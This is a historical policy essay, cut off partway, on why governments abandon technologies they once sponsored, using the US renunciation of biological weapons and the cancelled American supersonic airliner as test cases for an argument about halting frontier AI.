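# When Governments Abandon Technologies They Had Promoted

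## The question and how each case is examined

Governments have abandoned some of the technologies they once promoted. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Several governments gave up the fast breeder, a nuclear reactor designed to make more fissile fuel than it consumes. Governments also abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft and rockets, the state airships of the 1930s and the Space Shuttle. In each case the government was a sponsoring state, which means it funded, ordered or officially promoted the technology and did not merely regulate it.

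These episodes bear on the common belief that a state will defend a technology it has funded and publicly backed, and so can't be expected to stop even if the technology proves harmful. People now apply the same reasoning to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Governments promote frontier AI, and Chatham House reports that its defenders often answer calls for a slowdown by pointing to the race between the United States and China.

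The modern debate about giving up technologies goes back to *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy thought that no shield against the coming dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would work. He instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" (quoted in Matthijs Maas, *Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the right response.

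### The pessimistic argument

Kurzweil's claim covers a technology whoever builds it. The pessimistic argument concerns governments in particular, and there is a mechanism behind it:

1. A state that promotes a technology spends money that it cannot recover (a sunk cost), and officials then cite the spending as a reason to go on.
2. The programme brings jobs and contracts, and so legislators who will vote for it. Leaders stake their prestige on its success.
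3. Agencies come to depend on the programme for their budgets, and sometimes the same agency has to judge its risks.
4. Rivals are working on the technology, or seem to be, and stopping looks like handing it to them.
5. When warnings arrive, the people who could stop the programme therefore have reasons to discount them, and they keep going.

The first step has good experimental evidence behind it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine that they ran an airline company which had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. The work was 90% complete when another firm began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last tenth of the money anyway. In a second group, asked whether to spend $1 million on such a plane with nothing yet invested, only 10 of 60 said yes. A third version is closer to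 the position of officials, who spend other people's money, because the students judged the original project as outsiders to the company. Support fell, but 37 of 58 still wanted to finish the plane.

Politicians and businessmen have also used this reasoning openly. In 1981 a US senator said that ending a waterway project that had already cost $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". A nuclear industry executive, whom Arkes and Blumer also quote, predicted that "no administration would abort a $200 billion national investment in nuclear energy". He advised the industry to start building new plants before opponents noticed. These statements don't prove that sunk costs influenced the votes, and Arkes and Blumer allow that the senators may have had other motives. Finishing a project that nobody should have started can also be sensible, if the remaining cost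 is less than the value of the finished project.

The best evidence on jobs and contracts comes from economists. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) presents case histories of six American programmes, including the supersonic airliner, the Space Shuttle and the breeder reactor. Linda Cohen told the journalist Anne Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that in four of the six, officials did not rearrange the programme once it looked unlikely to work. Her main example was the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a demonstration plant planned for Tennessee. She said the reasons for building it had gone by 1975, yet the government kept trying for another eight years, with subcontracts all over the country. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) goes further and claims that a majority of the House of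 Representatives had received public works for their districts in exchange for their votes. Sokolski campaigned against the reactor, so his is a participant's account. But *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of a different programme, gives a similar picture of Washington in 1971, when neither Congress nor the Nixon administration was willing to let the big aerospace companies decline.

The third step fits the US Atomic Energy Commission almost exactly. A 1954 act made the Commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to *Our History*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over regulation, a growing number of critics during the 1960s charged that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax. Sokolski adds that the Commission had a motive for pursuing the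 breeder, because by the mid-1960s it had built more than enough capacity to enrich uranium, was running short of large projects, and needed a new one to justify its existence.

The supersonic airliner shows how strongly fear of rivals can influence a government, even without sunk costs. Its first advocates were the aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the US Air Force. *Advice and Dissent* attributes the government's commitment to a belief that such aircraft were the next inevitable advance and a fear that the Soviet Union or an Anglo-French partnership would dominate the market. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates went into President Kennedy's proposal, had concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program" (SST stands for supersonic transport). The government went ahead despite this warning, when it still had little money invested.

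Cohen and Noll had already put much of this into a theory in *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983). They argued that once a project has begun, politicians gain by rushing the research to reach the demonstration stage, by continuing after they know the expected payoff is not worth the cost, and by redefining the goals so that commercial success matters less. They tested the theory on Clinch River and the Shuttle and thought it fitted both. But they also found that such projects are not especially attractive as a way of handing out local benefits. That is hard to reconcile with the second step, and it suggests that jobs better explain why a programme survives than why it starts.

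The argument has two weaknesses even before one looks at any abandoned programme. First, nearly all of this evidence shows governments persisting with wasteful investments, and a government that tolerates an expensive reactor may still reject a dangerous one. Second, political support can fade. Cohen herself told Michaud that when the price of oil fell, politicians lost interest in alternative energy and the funding "dropped like a rock". Clinch River, the favourite example of a programme that nobody could stop, ended in 1983, when the Senate voted 56 to 40 against it.

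### What would count against it

The simplest form of the argument is that sponsors never abandon technologies they have promoted, so one good case is enough to refute it. In such a case, the government must have made a real sacrifice to end its own programme, for instance by writing off a large investment, putting people out of work or giving up something its own officials still wanted. A government that drops a scheme nobody cares about any more gives up very little, so its decision is weak evidence.

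A second version of the pessimist's claim is harder to refute. In this version, sponsors abandon a technology only when it has failed, costs too much or has a better competitor, and never because it is dangerous. A counterexample would have to be a programme that worked, that the sponsor wanted and could not easily replace, and that ended because of the harm it might do. Governments usually have mixed motives, so few cases are likely to meet all these conditions. Most will bear on only part of the question, and it takes some detail to see which part.

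A collection of abandoned programmes can establish that sponsors sometimes stop, and something about the conditions under which they do, but not how often. It leaves out the programmes that survived, a selection effect that makes stopping look easier than it is. Scholars disagree even about how rare stopping is. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, found ending a programme "politically so difficult" that there were few instances to study. Maas, whose survey includes technologies that states delayed or never built, has a long list and suspects that it is incomplete.

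### What counts as abandonment

Abandonment means that the sponsor ends its own programme or bans the technology at home. It takes several forms. In a renunciation, the state declares that it will no longer develop or hold a kind of technology, as the United States did with biological weapons. A cancellation ends a project before it enters regular service, as happened to the American supersonic airliner. A phase-out closes working plants on a legal timetable, as Germany did with its nuclear reactors. A retirement withdraws a machine after years of use, as happened to the Space Shuttle in 2011.

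These forms of abandonment differ in how much the sponsor loses. A government that cancels a project loses what it has spent and the benefits it hoped for. Phasing out working power stations also takes away electricity that people already use, which the government has to replace. All else being equal, a phase-out is better evidence than a cancellation that the sponsor was willing to accept losses for its decision.

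Some events only look like abandonment. In a pause, the sponsor keeps the staff, the budget and the intention to resume. NASA, for example, grounded the Shuttle after the loss of Challenger in 1986 and flew it again in 1988. A programme also continues when only its contractor or agency changes. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after years of attacks on its safety rules, but divided its work between the new NRC and an Energy Research and Development Administration, which both opened on the same day in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). Both supporters and critics of nuclear power had wanted the split.

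A programme that comes back under a new name is the hardest to recognise. Cohen and Noll's theory predicts something close to this, since a sponsor that can redefine the goals does not have to admit that the old ones failed. The Clinch River reactor came close to being such a case. The Energy Department planned to take all or most of the plutonium for its first years from the nuclear weapons stockpile and replace it with plutonium made in the reactor. In Sokolski's view, this would have turned a civilian power project into a military production reactor. So when a government announces that a programme is over, it is worth checking whether the same organisations went on building much the same thing for a different stated purpose.

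Bans on privately developed products are a weaker test. The usual example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to end it, and they succeeded in stopping something harmful. But private companies had developed CFCs and profited from them. Governments had no CFC programme to write off, no agency that depended on its budget, and no promise to voters of a future built on CFCs. Most of the steps in the pessimistic argument therefore did not apply. The ban is evidence that states can overrule an industry, but only indirect evidence of what they do when the project is their own.

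### Six questions for each case

Six questions help to separate a costly abandonment from a cheap one, and a decision about danger from a decision about money.

1. What was the technology's military value in the sponsor's eyes? Military value means what the sponsor's own defence officials thought the technology added to the weapons they already had. Their opinion at the time matters more than the verdict of later experts, because it was the one that the decision-makers had in front of them. Hindsight misleads in a particular way, as Maas points out: people look back at a technology that a state gave up out of concern about risk or cost, and assume that it could never have worked and that the state knew as much.

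2. Did the sponsor have a substitute, that is, another technology that did most of the same job at the time of the decision? Airlines already had subsonic jets, for example, and *Advice and Dissent* reports that even the manufacturers competing for the supersonic contract could make only a marginal case against them. A replacement that turned up ten years later does not count, since nobody could have relied on it.

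3. How far had the technology got, and what did it earn? Maas suggests that restraint came more easily where development was long, the payoff uncertain and nothing profitable came out along the way. The people who run programmes seem to understand this. Small science projects do not last, Cohen told Michaud, so their backers try to make a project "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right". It follows that the end of a mature technology with paying customers is much stronger evidence than the end of a prototype.

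4. Who had the power to stop it? In some cases one president could decide, and in others it took a vote in a legislature or a referendum. Maas counts firm control by a single institution among the things that made restraint easier, presumably because only one body had to change its mind. That body may also be the one with the most to lose. DeLeon's remedy was to give agencies internal incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end the bad ones, which implies that in his view they had too few.

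5. What was the hazard, who bore it, and had anyone seen it happen? A hazard is possible harm from the technology working badly or from its use. Sometimes it falls on users, such as a crew that has accepted the risk, and sometimes on bystanders who have not. A hazard that experts predict may also weigh less with a government than one that has made the news. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 melted about half of a reactor's core, and the NRC's history treats it as the point at which the safety debate stopped being hypothetical. The regulator responded with more attention to operator training, emergency planning and small equipment failures, and nuclear power in the United States continued. A visible accident is evidently not enough by itself. The order of events matters too, because an accident cannot explain a decision that the government had already made.

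6. What did rivals do, and did the decision last? If a sponsor stopped while its rivals carried on, the fourth step of the pessimistic argument failed in that case. If the rivals had already lost interest, the case is no test of that step at all. As for duration, a decision that the next government reverses is closer to a pause. Even a lasting one needs some care, because engineers find other work and factories close, and after a decade or two a state may stay out of a technology mainly because it would be expensive to start again.

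## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969–1970

Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons made by living things) from bombs or spray tanks to sicken people who breathe them in or to blight crops. The United States worked on such weapons from 1942 and had a working arsenal by the late 1960s. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the arsenal. No treaty required him to, and he did not wait for the Soviet Union to make the same promise.

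Giving up biological weapons was a real sacrifice for the United States, but it looks smaller on closer examination. The case at first seems close to refuting the pessimistic argument because the weapons had performed well in trials, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) wanted to keep them, and the US government had little idea what the Soviet Union was building.

### The arsenal

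The programme began during the Second World War. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked the United States for 500,000 anthrax bombs, in case Germany used germs first, and the Americans built a plant in Indiana that was still preparing for production when the war ended. The work continued after Germany's defeat. In *Biological warfare*, a 2000 review in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker attributes this to bureaucratic momentum and fear of a covert attack, which is roughly what the pessimistic argument would predict. In 1953 the government added a factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas to grow the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a long and debilitating fever.

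By the late 1960s the Army had three lethal agents: anthrax, tularemia and botulinum toxin. It had four more, which officials called incapacitants, meant to make people too ill to fight: brucellosis, Q fever, Venezuelan equine encephalitis and a toxin from staphylococcus bacteria. Refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff held the filled bomblets and spray tanks.

The United States stockpiled only small quantities of biological agents, except for crop diseases. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of a 1969 meeting at which General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the stockpile as "pounds, not tons". *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) cites a 1970 inventory that listed 220 pounds of anthrax. All the agents decayed in storage, and replacing the wheat rust, a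 fungus, took 16 tons and $800,000 a year.

Wheeler put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year. Research cost about another $20 million. The factory probably mattered more to the Joint Chiefs than the stockpile did, because it could begin production within 30 days, while reopening a closed one would take two or three years.

### How the review began

The trouble started with a chemical weapon. In 1968 the Army tested nerve gas in the open air at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and the gas reached sheep grazing outside the test site. Tucker's review reports that 3,000 sheep died. His later study with the historian Erin Mahan, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), puts the number killed or injured at more than 6,000.

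Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, a manufactured poison that acts fast and cannot multiply. But officials and critics spoke of "chemical and biological warfare", or CBW, as a single subject, so people who were angry about one programme also objected to the other. American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam added to the anger.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, expected the criticism to grow. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the President's national security adviser, to ask for an immediate study of both programmes. Kissinger agreed, and on 28 May issued the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), or NSSM 59. In it he told the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the President's science adviser and the arms control agency to examine the threat, the existing programmes and the alternatives. Nixon later said there had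 been no such review for more than 15 years.

Defence ministers rarely invite other departments to judge their weapons. Laird's reason for doing so becomes clearer from a staff meeting that followed that summer. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers, he wanted his officials to drop the term CBW because it lumped two separate programmes together. He cared a good deal about chemical weapons and hardly at all about biological ones, and the public was treating them as the same thing.

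While the departments were still writing, the President's Science Advisory Committee finished its own study over the summer and recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Laird then halted the production of biological agents, on 15 August according to Tucker and Mahan. Pine Bluff kept its equipment and could start again. But without new production the stockpile was already decaying by the autumn, and anyone who wanted to keep the weapons had to argue for restarting production.

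Lee DuBridge, the science adviser, pressed the committee's recommendations on Kissinger in October. So did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, who supplied studies of the weapons' high risk and limited use. At the end of that month the National Security Council staff boiled the review down to four choices:

1. Keep a full capability, with lethal and incapacitating agents.
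2. Keep the incapacitants only.
3. Keep no weapons, but continue research for both attack and defence.
4. Confine research to defence.

The Defense Secretary's office recommended the fourth choice, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed. According to the same summary, the first choice would have required larger programmes than the country had, so the Chiefs could not simply defend the existing programmes as adequate.

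### The decision

Nixon took the question to the National Security Council on 18 November. He began by calling it a difficult and unpleasant subject about which they had little real knowledge. Wheeler then argued for keeping the weapons, mainly as a deterrent. If deterrence failed, he said, the United States would have a modest ability to answer in kind. Without it, the President would have to respond with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, and a nuclear response might escalate. He added that the programme was cheap, that nobody could verify what an enemy had, and that being unable to reply would be a catastrophe.

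This was a reasonable argument, and DuBridge answered it on practical grounds. An infection might take two weeks to appear, and retaliation would need another two weeks to take effect, far too late to influence the battle. Scientists also did not know how the agents would spread or whether they might start epidemics. Laird said more bluntly that biological weapons did not deter. He proposed to renounce them and continue with immunisation and research.

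Only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the arsenal, and Wheeler gave way more easily than his opening remarks suggested. He told the meeting that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they would like at least a minimal research programme for defence. William Rogers, the Secretary of State, concluded that there was not really much disagreement.

Congress also acted through a military procurement act, approved on 19 November, the day after the meeting, and amended the next year. According to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), the act restricted the transport, open-air testing, purchase and disposal of lethal chemical agents and all biological agents. These limits would have made the programme harder to run, but it was the President who ended it.

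President Nixon announced the decision at the White House on 25 November 1969. The formal orders are in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35. The United States would give up all biological warfare, including the use of incapacitants. It would limit its work to defensive research, such as vaccines, although scientists could still study offensive uses as far as defence required. The Secretary of Defense was to propose how to dispose of the existing weapons stocks.

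Under the same memorandum, the United States kept its chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack or retaliate against one, and promised not to use them first. That promise did not cover tear gas and herbicides. Nixon also abolished the term CBW, as Laird had wanted.

### The toxin question

NSDM 35 did not specify whether toxins belonged to the chemical or the biological weapons programme. Toxins come from living organisms but are themselves chemicals that cannot reproduce. In December the *New York Times* reported that government agencies disagreed about how to classify them, and on 31 December Kissinger ordered another review.

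Kissinger's staff and DuBridge considered toxins to be chemicals because toxins don't replicate. In their view, the United States could have kept them without breaking its promise to give up biological weapons. The stock was small, with 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal toxin, but the Joint Chiefs wanted the option of making more by any method.

David Packard, Laird's deputy, acknowledged in February 1970 that the United States did not yet know how to make toxins chemically. To have a toxin arsenal, it would have had to keep growing bacteria in bulk, and it would have been hard to persuade anyone that this was not a biological weapons programme. On 20 February Nixon renounced toxins as well, whether made by bacteria or by chemists. Under his advisers' own definition, he could have kept them, but he presumably gave them up because his first announcement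 would otherwise have lost most of its value.

### Why Nixon could give them up

The Council's staff had concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility". They were slow, their effects were hard to predict, and in an all-out war they would probably be redundant beside nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons could also already deter a germ attack on American cities. But the country had no other effective incapacitating weapon, and planners could imagine using biological incapacitants before an amphibious landing. The staff thought these would help only against a poorly equipped enemy that could not strike back, and only if the United States used them first.

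So most of the US government's own officials saw little military value in biological weapons. Nixon probably would not have renounced them otherwise. The United States also still had nuclear weapons to fall back on, whereas South Africa had no stronger weapon in reserve when it later gave up its nuclear arsenal.

Low military value can't be the whole explanation, though. The United States had had a nuclear arsenal for two decades, and incubation periods were the same in 1969 as in 1953, yet the programme had survived. By 1969 it had become harder to defend politically. Laird told Kissinger the day before the meeting that people could support biological research but that nobody could support biological warfare. The staff papers list political disadvantages beside almost every option that kept the weapons. Nixon also saw an opportunity in giving them up. According to his chief of staff's diary,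 which Wampler cites, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this. Tucker and Mahan conclude that Nixon treated the question as a military and political calculation, not a moral one.

Public revulsion therefore mattered, but mostly through its effect on officials who had other priorities. The clearest example is the wish to keep chemical weapons. The United States held about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and the Pentagon wanted to replace some of them with binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous ingredients apart until use. Laird complained at the meeting that people who opposed biological warfare also opposed chemical warfare, which he considered necessary. If he could separate the two, he could concede biological weapons, which he did not need, to the critics. Tucker adds in his review that the renunciation may also have been meant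 to deflect criticism of the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

This manoeuvre only half worked. Mauroni writes that Congress and others continued to treat chemical and biological weapons together, which hindered the modernisation of chemical weapons. According to a later National Security Council staff paper, nobody at a higher level had ever defined what the chemical deterrent should consist of. Nixon had also promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war, but disputes over tear gas and herbicides helped delay its approval until December 1974. Still, the American chemical arsenal outlasted the biological one by about fifty years. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical stockpile in July 2023.

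The programme also had few supporters. In the minutes nobody mentions jobs or the money already spent, which is the first step of the pessimistic argument. Nixon did expect opposition from the Armed Services Committee, but the programme had nothing like the Clinch River reactor's subcontracts all over the country, and the administration tried to limit the harm to those who did depend on the work. It planned to halve the research budget to $10 million instead of ending it, and to hand the Fort Detrick laboratories in Maryland and the Pine Bluff factory to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Nixon had remarked at the meeting that moving some programmes there "relaxes the scientists". And because he could decide alone, legislators had no chance to form a coalition to defend the weapons.

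### A weapon that worked

The Army's field trials strongly suggest that the biological weapons the United States gave up were effective. In 1964, according to Tucker, American aircraft flew 20 night-time tests over the mid-Pacific, each releasing a cloud of infectious bacteria upwind of tugboats that carried caged monkeys. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, so an attack of that kind could cover an entire city.

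Tucker therefore rejects the official explanation. Nixon had told the public that biological weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these claims demonstrably false, because the trials had shown the agents to be fairly predictable under a wide range of conditions and none in the arsenal spread from person to person. In his account, Nixon ended the programme just as it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort".

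He is right about the power of the weapons, but "demonstrably false" goes too far. Mosquitoes can carry Venezuelan equine encephalitis, so a disease that does not pass between people may still persist after an attack, and DuBridge told the Council in private that he was unsure about epidemics. Weapons that behave predictably in a trial over open sea may also not do so in a war. The trials do show that uncertainty about the effects did not make the weapons harmless, and officials knew this. The staff summary's description of the weapons begins by noting that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. According to a footnote in the final review paper, test results to date indicated that some control was possible in uses other than a strategic attack.

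A weapon that could kill a city could still have "low military value," because military value depends on which weapons a state already has. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained very little from a second way to destroy the same cities, particularly one that took days to work. The same spray tank would have been an enormous gain for a country with no warheads.

One argument for renunciation was that it would discourage other countries from developing a "poor man's atomic bomb". Nuclear weapons were expensive and few states could build them, which suited the United States. Biological agents were cheap, and the Council's staff believed that virtually any industrial nation could produce them. If they spread, small countries would be able to threaten American cities, and a larger American stockpile would not prevent this. Continuing the programme would suggest to other governments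 that the weapons were valuable. If the strongest military power publicly gave them up and described them as unreliable, those governments might decide that they were not worth developing.

By this argument, the success of the trials was itself a reason to stop. Tucker finds this more plausible than the idea that the dead sheep influenced the President, and he points out that the message to other countries was misleading, since the Americans had good evidence that the weapons worked. The documents offer only limited support for the argument. Nobody raises it in the minutes of 18 November, and Nixon's announcement contains only a general hope that others would follow the American example. The argument may have influenced the scientists who advised on the decision more than the politicians who made it.

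If hazard did play a part in the decision, officials were concerned about harm to American bystanders from other people's weapons. That is weaker evidence of restraint than a sponsor giving up a useful weapon because of what it might do to strangers.

### What followed

The Army destroyed the stockpile in 1971 and 1972. DuBridge had urged the administration to publicise the destruction because he worried people would otherwise doubt the promise. Some doubt was justified, since in 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the CIA had kept a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's orders.

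Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons at the Geneva disarmament conference in July 1969. American officials were wary because it provided for no on-site inspections, and according to Kissinger's briefing for the November meeting, nobody wanted to accept it as it stood. Once the United States had decided to disarm anyway, it had much less to lose from an unverifiable treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, including toxins, but allows defensive research. It still has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring. It said that it doubted anyone could verify the treaty and that inspections might expose biodefence work and business secrets.

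The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, said that one plant in Kazakhstan could produce about 300 tons of anthrax in a wartime production run, compared with the 220 pounds in the American inventory. In April 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people in the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

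Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker was reviewing, calls Nixon's renunciation naive and one of the grandest failures in recent political history. Tucker thinks that too harsh, and argues that many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. No one can know what would have happened, but Regis's criticism depends on the assumption that an American arsenal would have restrained the Soviet one, which it had not done before 1969, when both existed. Wampler also describes how American secrecy made the Soviets more suspicious. Research on offensive agents was still permitted for defensive purposes, which left room for classified work. This and the CIA's hidden stock helped persuade some in Moscow that the Americans had never stopped.

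The weakest part of the decision is that it still allowed defensive research. In 2001 *New York Times* journalists revealed secret American projects that included a plan to engineer a potentially deadlier anthrax, ostensibly to test defences, and reported that some officials feared a breach of the Convention. Such research falls far short of rebuilding the stockpile at Pine Bluff, but an outsider would have trouble distinguishing it from weapons development.

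In its compliance report of April 2025, the State Department assessed that Russia still maintained an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the Convention, and that North Korea had one as well. Russia denies this and accuses the United States in turn. No president has reversed Nixon's decision, although the fourth step of the pessimistic argument implies that the United States would have revived its programme after the scale of the Soviet deception became public in 1992, if not before. The reason the Council's staff gave in 1969 still applies, since an American stock of anthrax would not protect anybody from a Russian one.

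## Congress ends the American supersonic airliner, 1971

Sixteen months after Nixon ended the biological weapons programme by his own decision, Congress ended a programme he had fought to keep. In March 1971 both houses refused to keep funding the American supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner meant to carry almost 300 passengers at nearly three times the speed of sound. The government had spent close to $1 billion on it. Two foreign rivals, the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, were already making test flights.

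The SST is in some ways a better test of the pessimistic argument than biological weapons, because it had large sunk costs, contractors who wanted the work and competitors who were ahead. But it had almost no military value. Robert McNamara, the Defense Secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, expected that the armed forces would not need it and opposed spending Pentagon money on it.

### A plane to beat Concorde

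The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the programme and, like the Atomic Energy Commission, had a double duty. A 1958 law made it responsible for safe airways and also required it to "encourage and foster" civil aviation. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, traces the agency's active support for a supersonic airliner to a 1959 study group.

For a few years Congress paid only for research. Then in November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde together, and on 4 June 1963 Pan American ordered six. The next day President Kennedy told the graduating class of the Air Force Academy that the United States would build a better supersonic airliner. He promised that the government would spend no more than $750 million, that the manufacturers would pay a quarter of the development costs, and that the programme would stop if the plane had no commercial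 future.

The manufacturers did not want to risk a quarter of a billion dollars. Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, two financial advisers Kennedy had appointed, recommended in December 1963 that the government pay 90% instead, and the Johnson administration agreed. They also warned against racing Concorde to market with a similar plane. Johnson therefore let the Europeans go first and aimed for a clearly better plane. Concorde's aluminium skin limited it to about 1,450 miles an hour, and it had room for 128 passengers. The American plane would have a titanium skin, fly at 1,800 miles an hour and seat 298.

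On the last day of 1966 the FAA chose Boeing to build the airliner, with engines from General Electric. Boeing had won with a wing that swung on pivots. The wing would spread wide to give the heavy aircraft enough lift at take-off, then sweep back for supersonic flight. But the pivots had to support the whole aircraft in the air, and the structure around them grew so heavy that it left too little capacity for passengers. In 1968 Boeing went back to a fixed wing. American Heritage (2000) reports that by then Boeing could not hope to have the airliner in service before 1978, six years after the date planned for Concorde.

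Nixon ordered a review in 1969 before deciding whether to continue the programme. The working panels of an interdepartmental committee were largely negative, but James Beggs, the Transportation Department official who summarised their work, made their findings sound much more favourable. Lee DuBridge, the science adviser, complained in writing that the summary did not reflect the "general negative character" of the panels' reports. A separate group under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government stop funding the aircraft. It warned that getting from the prototypes to production could cost another $3 billion to $5 billion.

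Nixon announced that September that the SST would be built. The White House then refused to show Garwin's report to Congress, and released it only in August 1971, after a lawsuit and after Congress had ended the programme. When Nixon asked Walter Hickel, the Interior Secretary, for his views, Hickel wrote back with doubts about the plane's economics. The White House returned his letter with those paragraphs marked for deletion.

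This conduct fits well with the fifth step of the pessimistic argument, in which officials discount the warnings they receive. But the White House could not continue the SST on its own, because the program needed new money from Congress every year.

### The sonic boom

An aircraft flying slower than sound sends pressure waves ahead of it at the speed of sound, so the air begins to move aside before the aircraft arrives. A supersonic aircraft outruns those waves. The air has to move aside almost instantly, which creates shock waves that trail behind the aircraft in a cone. Where the cone touches the ground, people hear a boom and feel a jolt of pressure. The cone follows the aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound, so everybody under that part of the route hears the boom, not only those near where the aircraft "broke the sound barrier". The boom is weaker when the aircraft flies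 higher and stronger when the aircraft is bigger and heavier, and Boeing's plane would have weighed about 700,000 pounds.

The government knew that sonic booms might turn people against the SST and tested how much they would accept. Military aircraft flew over St Louis about 150 times in 1961 and 1962, and 5,000 people complained. In the largest test, over Oklahoma City in 1964, fighters produced a boom every hour on the hour in daylight for five months, and the testers gradually raised the intensity. Bell counts 1,254 flights, 15,452 complaints and 4,901 claims for damage. By November 1969 the government had paid $123,070 of these claims and had not settled another $128,788.

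People would probably have disliked an airline service more than the Oklahoma City tests, because the test booms came at regular times and fighters make weaker booms than a large airliner. The damage was fairly cheap to cover. Payments after the various tests came to between $400 and $700 per boom for every million people who heard it. At that rate, a flight whose boom reached five million people would have cost $7 to $12 for each of its 298 seats, which an airline could have added to the fare. Compensating millions of people for being startled several times a day would have been harder.

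Military accidents kept sonic booms in the news. In 1967 a boom brought down part of a barn roof in France and killed three farm workers. The next year a fighter made a low supersonic pass over the graduation ceremony at the Air Force Academy, where Kennedy had announced the SST five years before. The boom injured 15 people and broke $50,000 worth of windows.

In April 1970 the FAA announced plans to ban civil supersonic flight over the United States. The ban would address the most obvious objection to the plane, but it would also rule out the coast-to-coast routes on which an SST could have saved Americans about four hours.

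### From Lundberg to the Coalition Against the SST

In the early 1960s the opposition centered largely on the Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, then took the lead with the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, formed in 1967. The Coalition Against the SST directed the final campaign in 1970 and 1971. Suisman traces this history in *The Great Boomdoggle* and concludes that the boom was the key to the movement's victory. Bell thinks the boom mattered less in the last debates, because the SST's supporters had by then accepted a ban on supersonic flight over land. Both can be right, since the boom had already united the opponents and forced the FAA to give way.

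Early critics in Congress failed to cut the program's funding. Roman Pucinski, whose Illinois district lay beside Chicago's O'Hare airport, tried in 1963 to delete almost all of that year's $60 million and lost by 70 votes to 125. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin complained that a government paying nearly the whole bill would end up running the companies. His attempts to cut the money in 1966, 1967 and 1969 also failed.

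By the end of the decade airport noise had become a separate problem. Boeing expected the SST to be quieter than a 707 under the flight path, because it would climb more steeply. To the side of the runway it would be much louder, at 124 decibels against 108 on a scale adjusted for annoyance. Garwin compared one SST taking off to fifty ordinary jets. That is roughly right for sound energy, but perceived noise rises much more slowly than energy. Karl Kryter, who had devised the scale, thought Garwin's comparison was overkill. He put the increase in noisiness at 300% to 400%, which he still considered unacceptable.

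Leo Beranek, an acoustics expert who supported the SST, said that quieter engines would raise the aircraft's weight from 750,000 pounds to nearly 800,000. The added weight was about equal to the payload of roughly 50,000 pounds, so a quieter SST would have had to carry fewer passengers or fly shorter distances.

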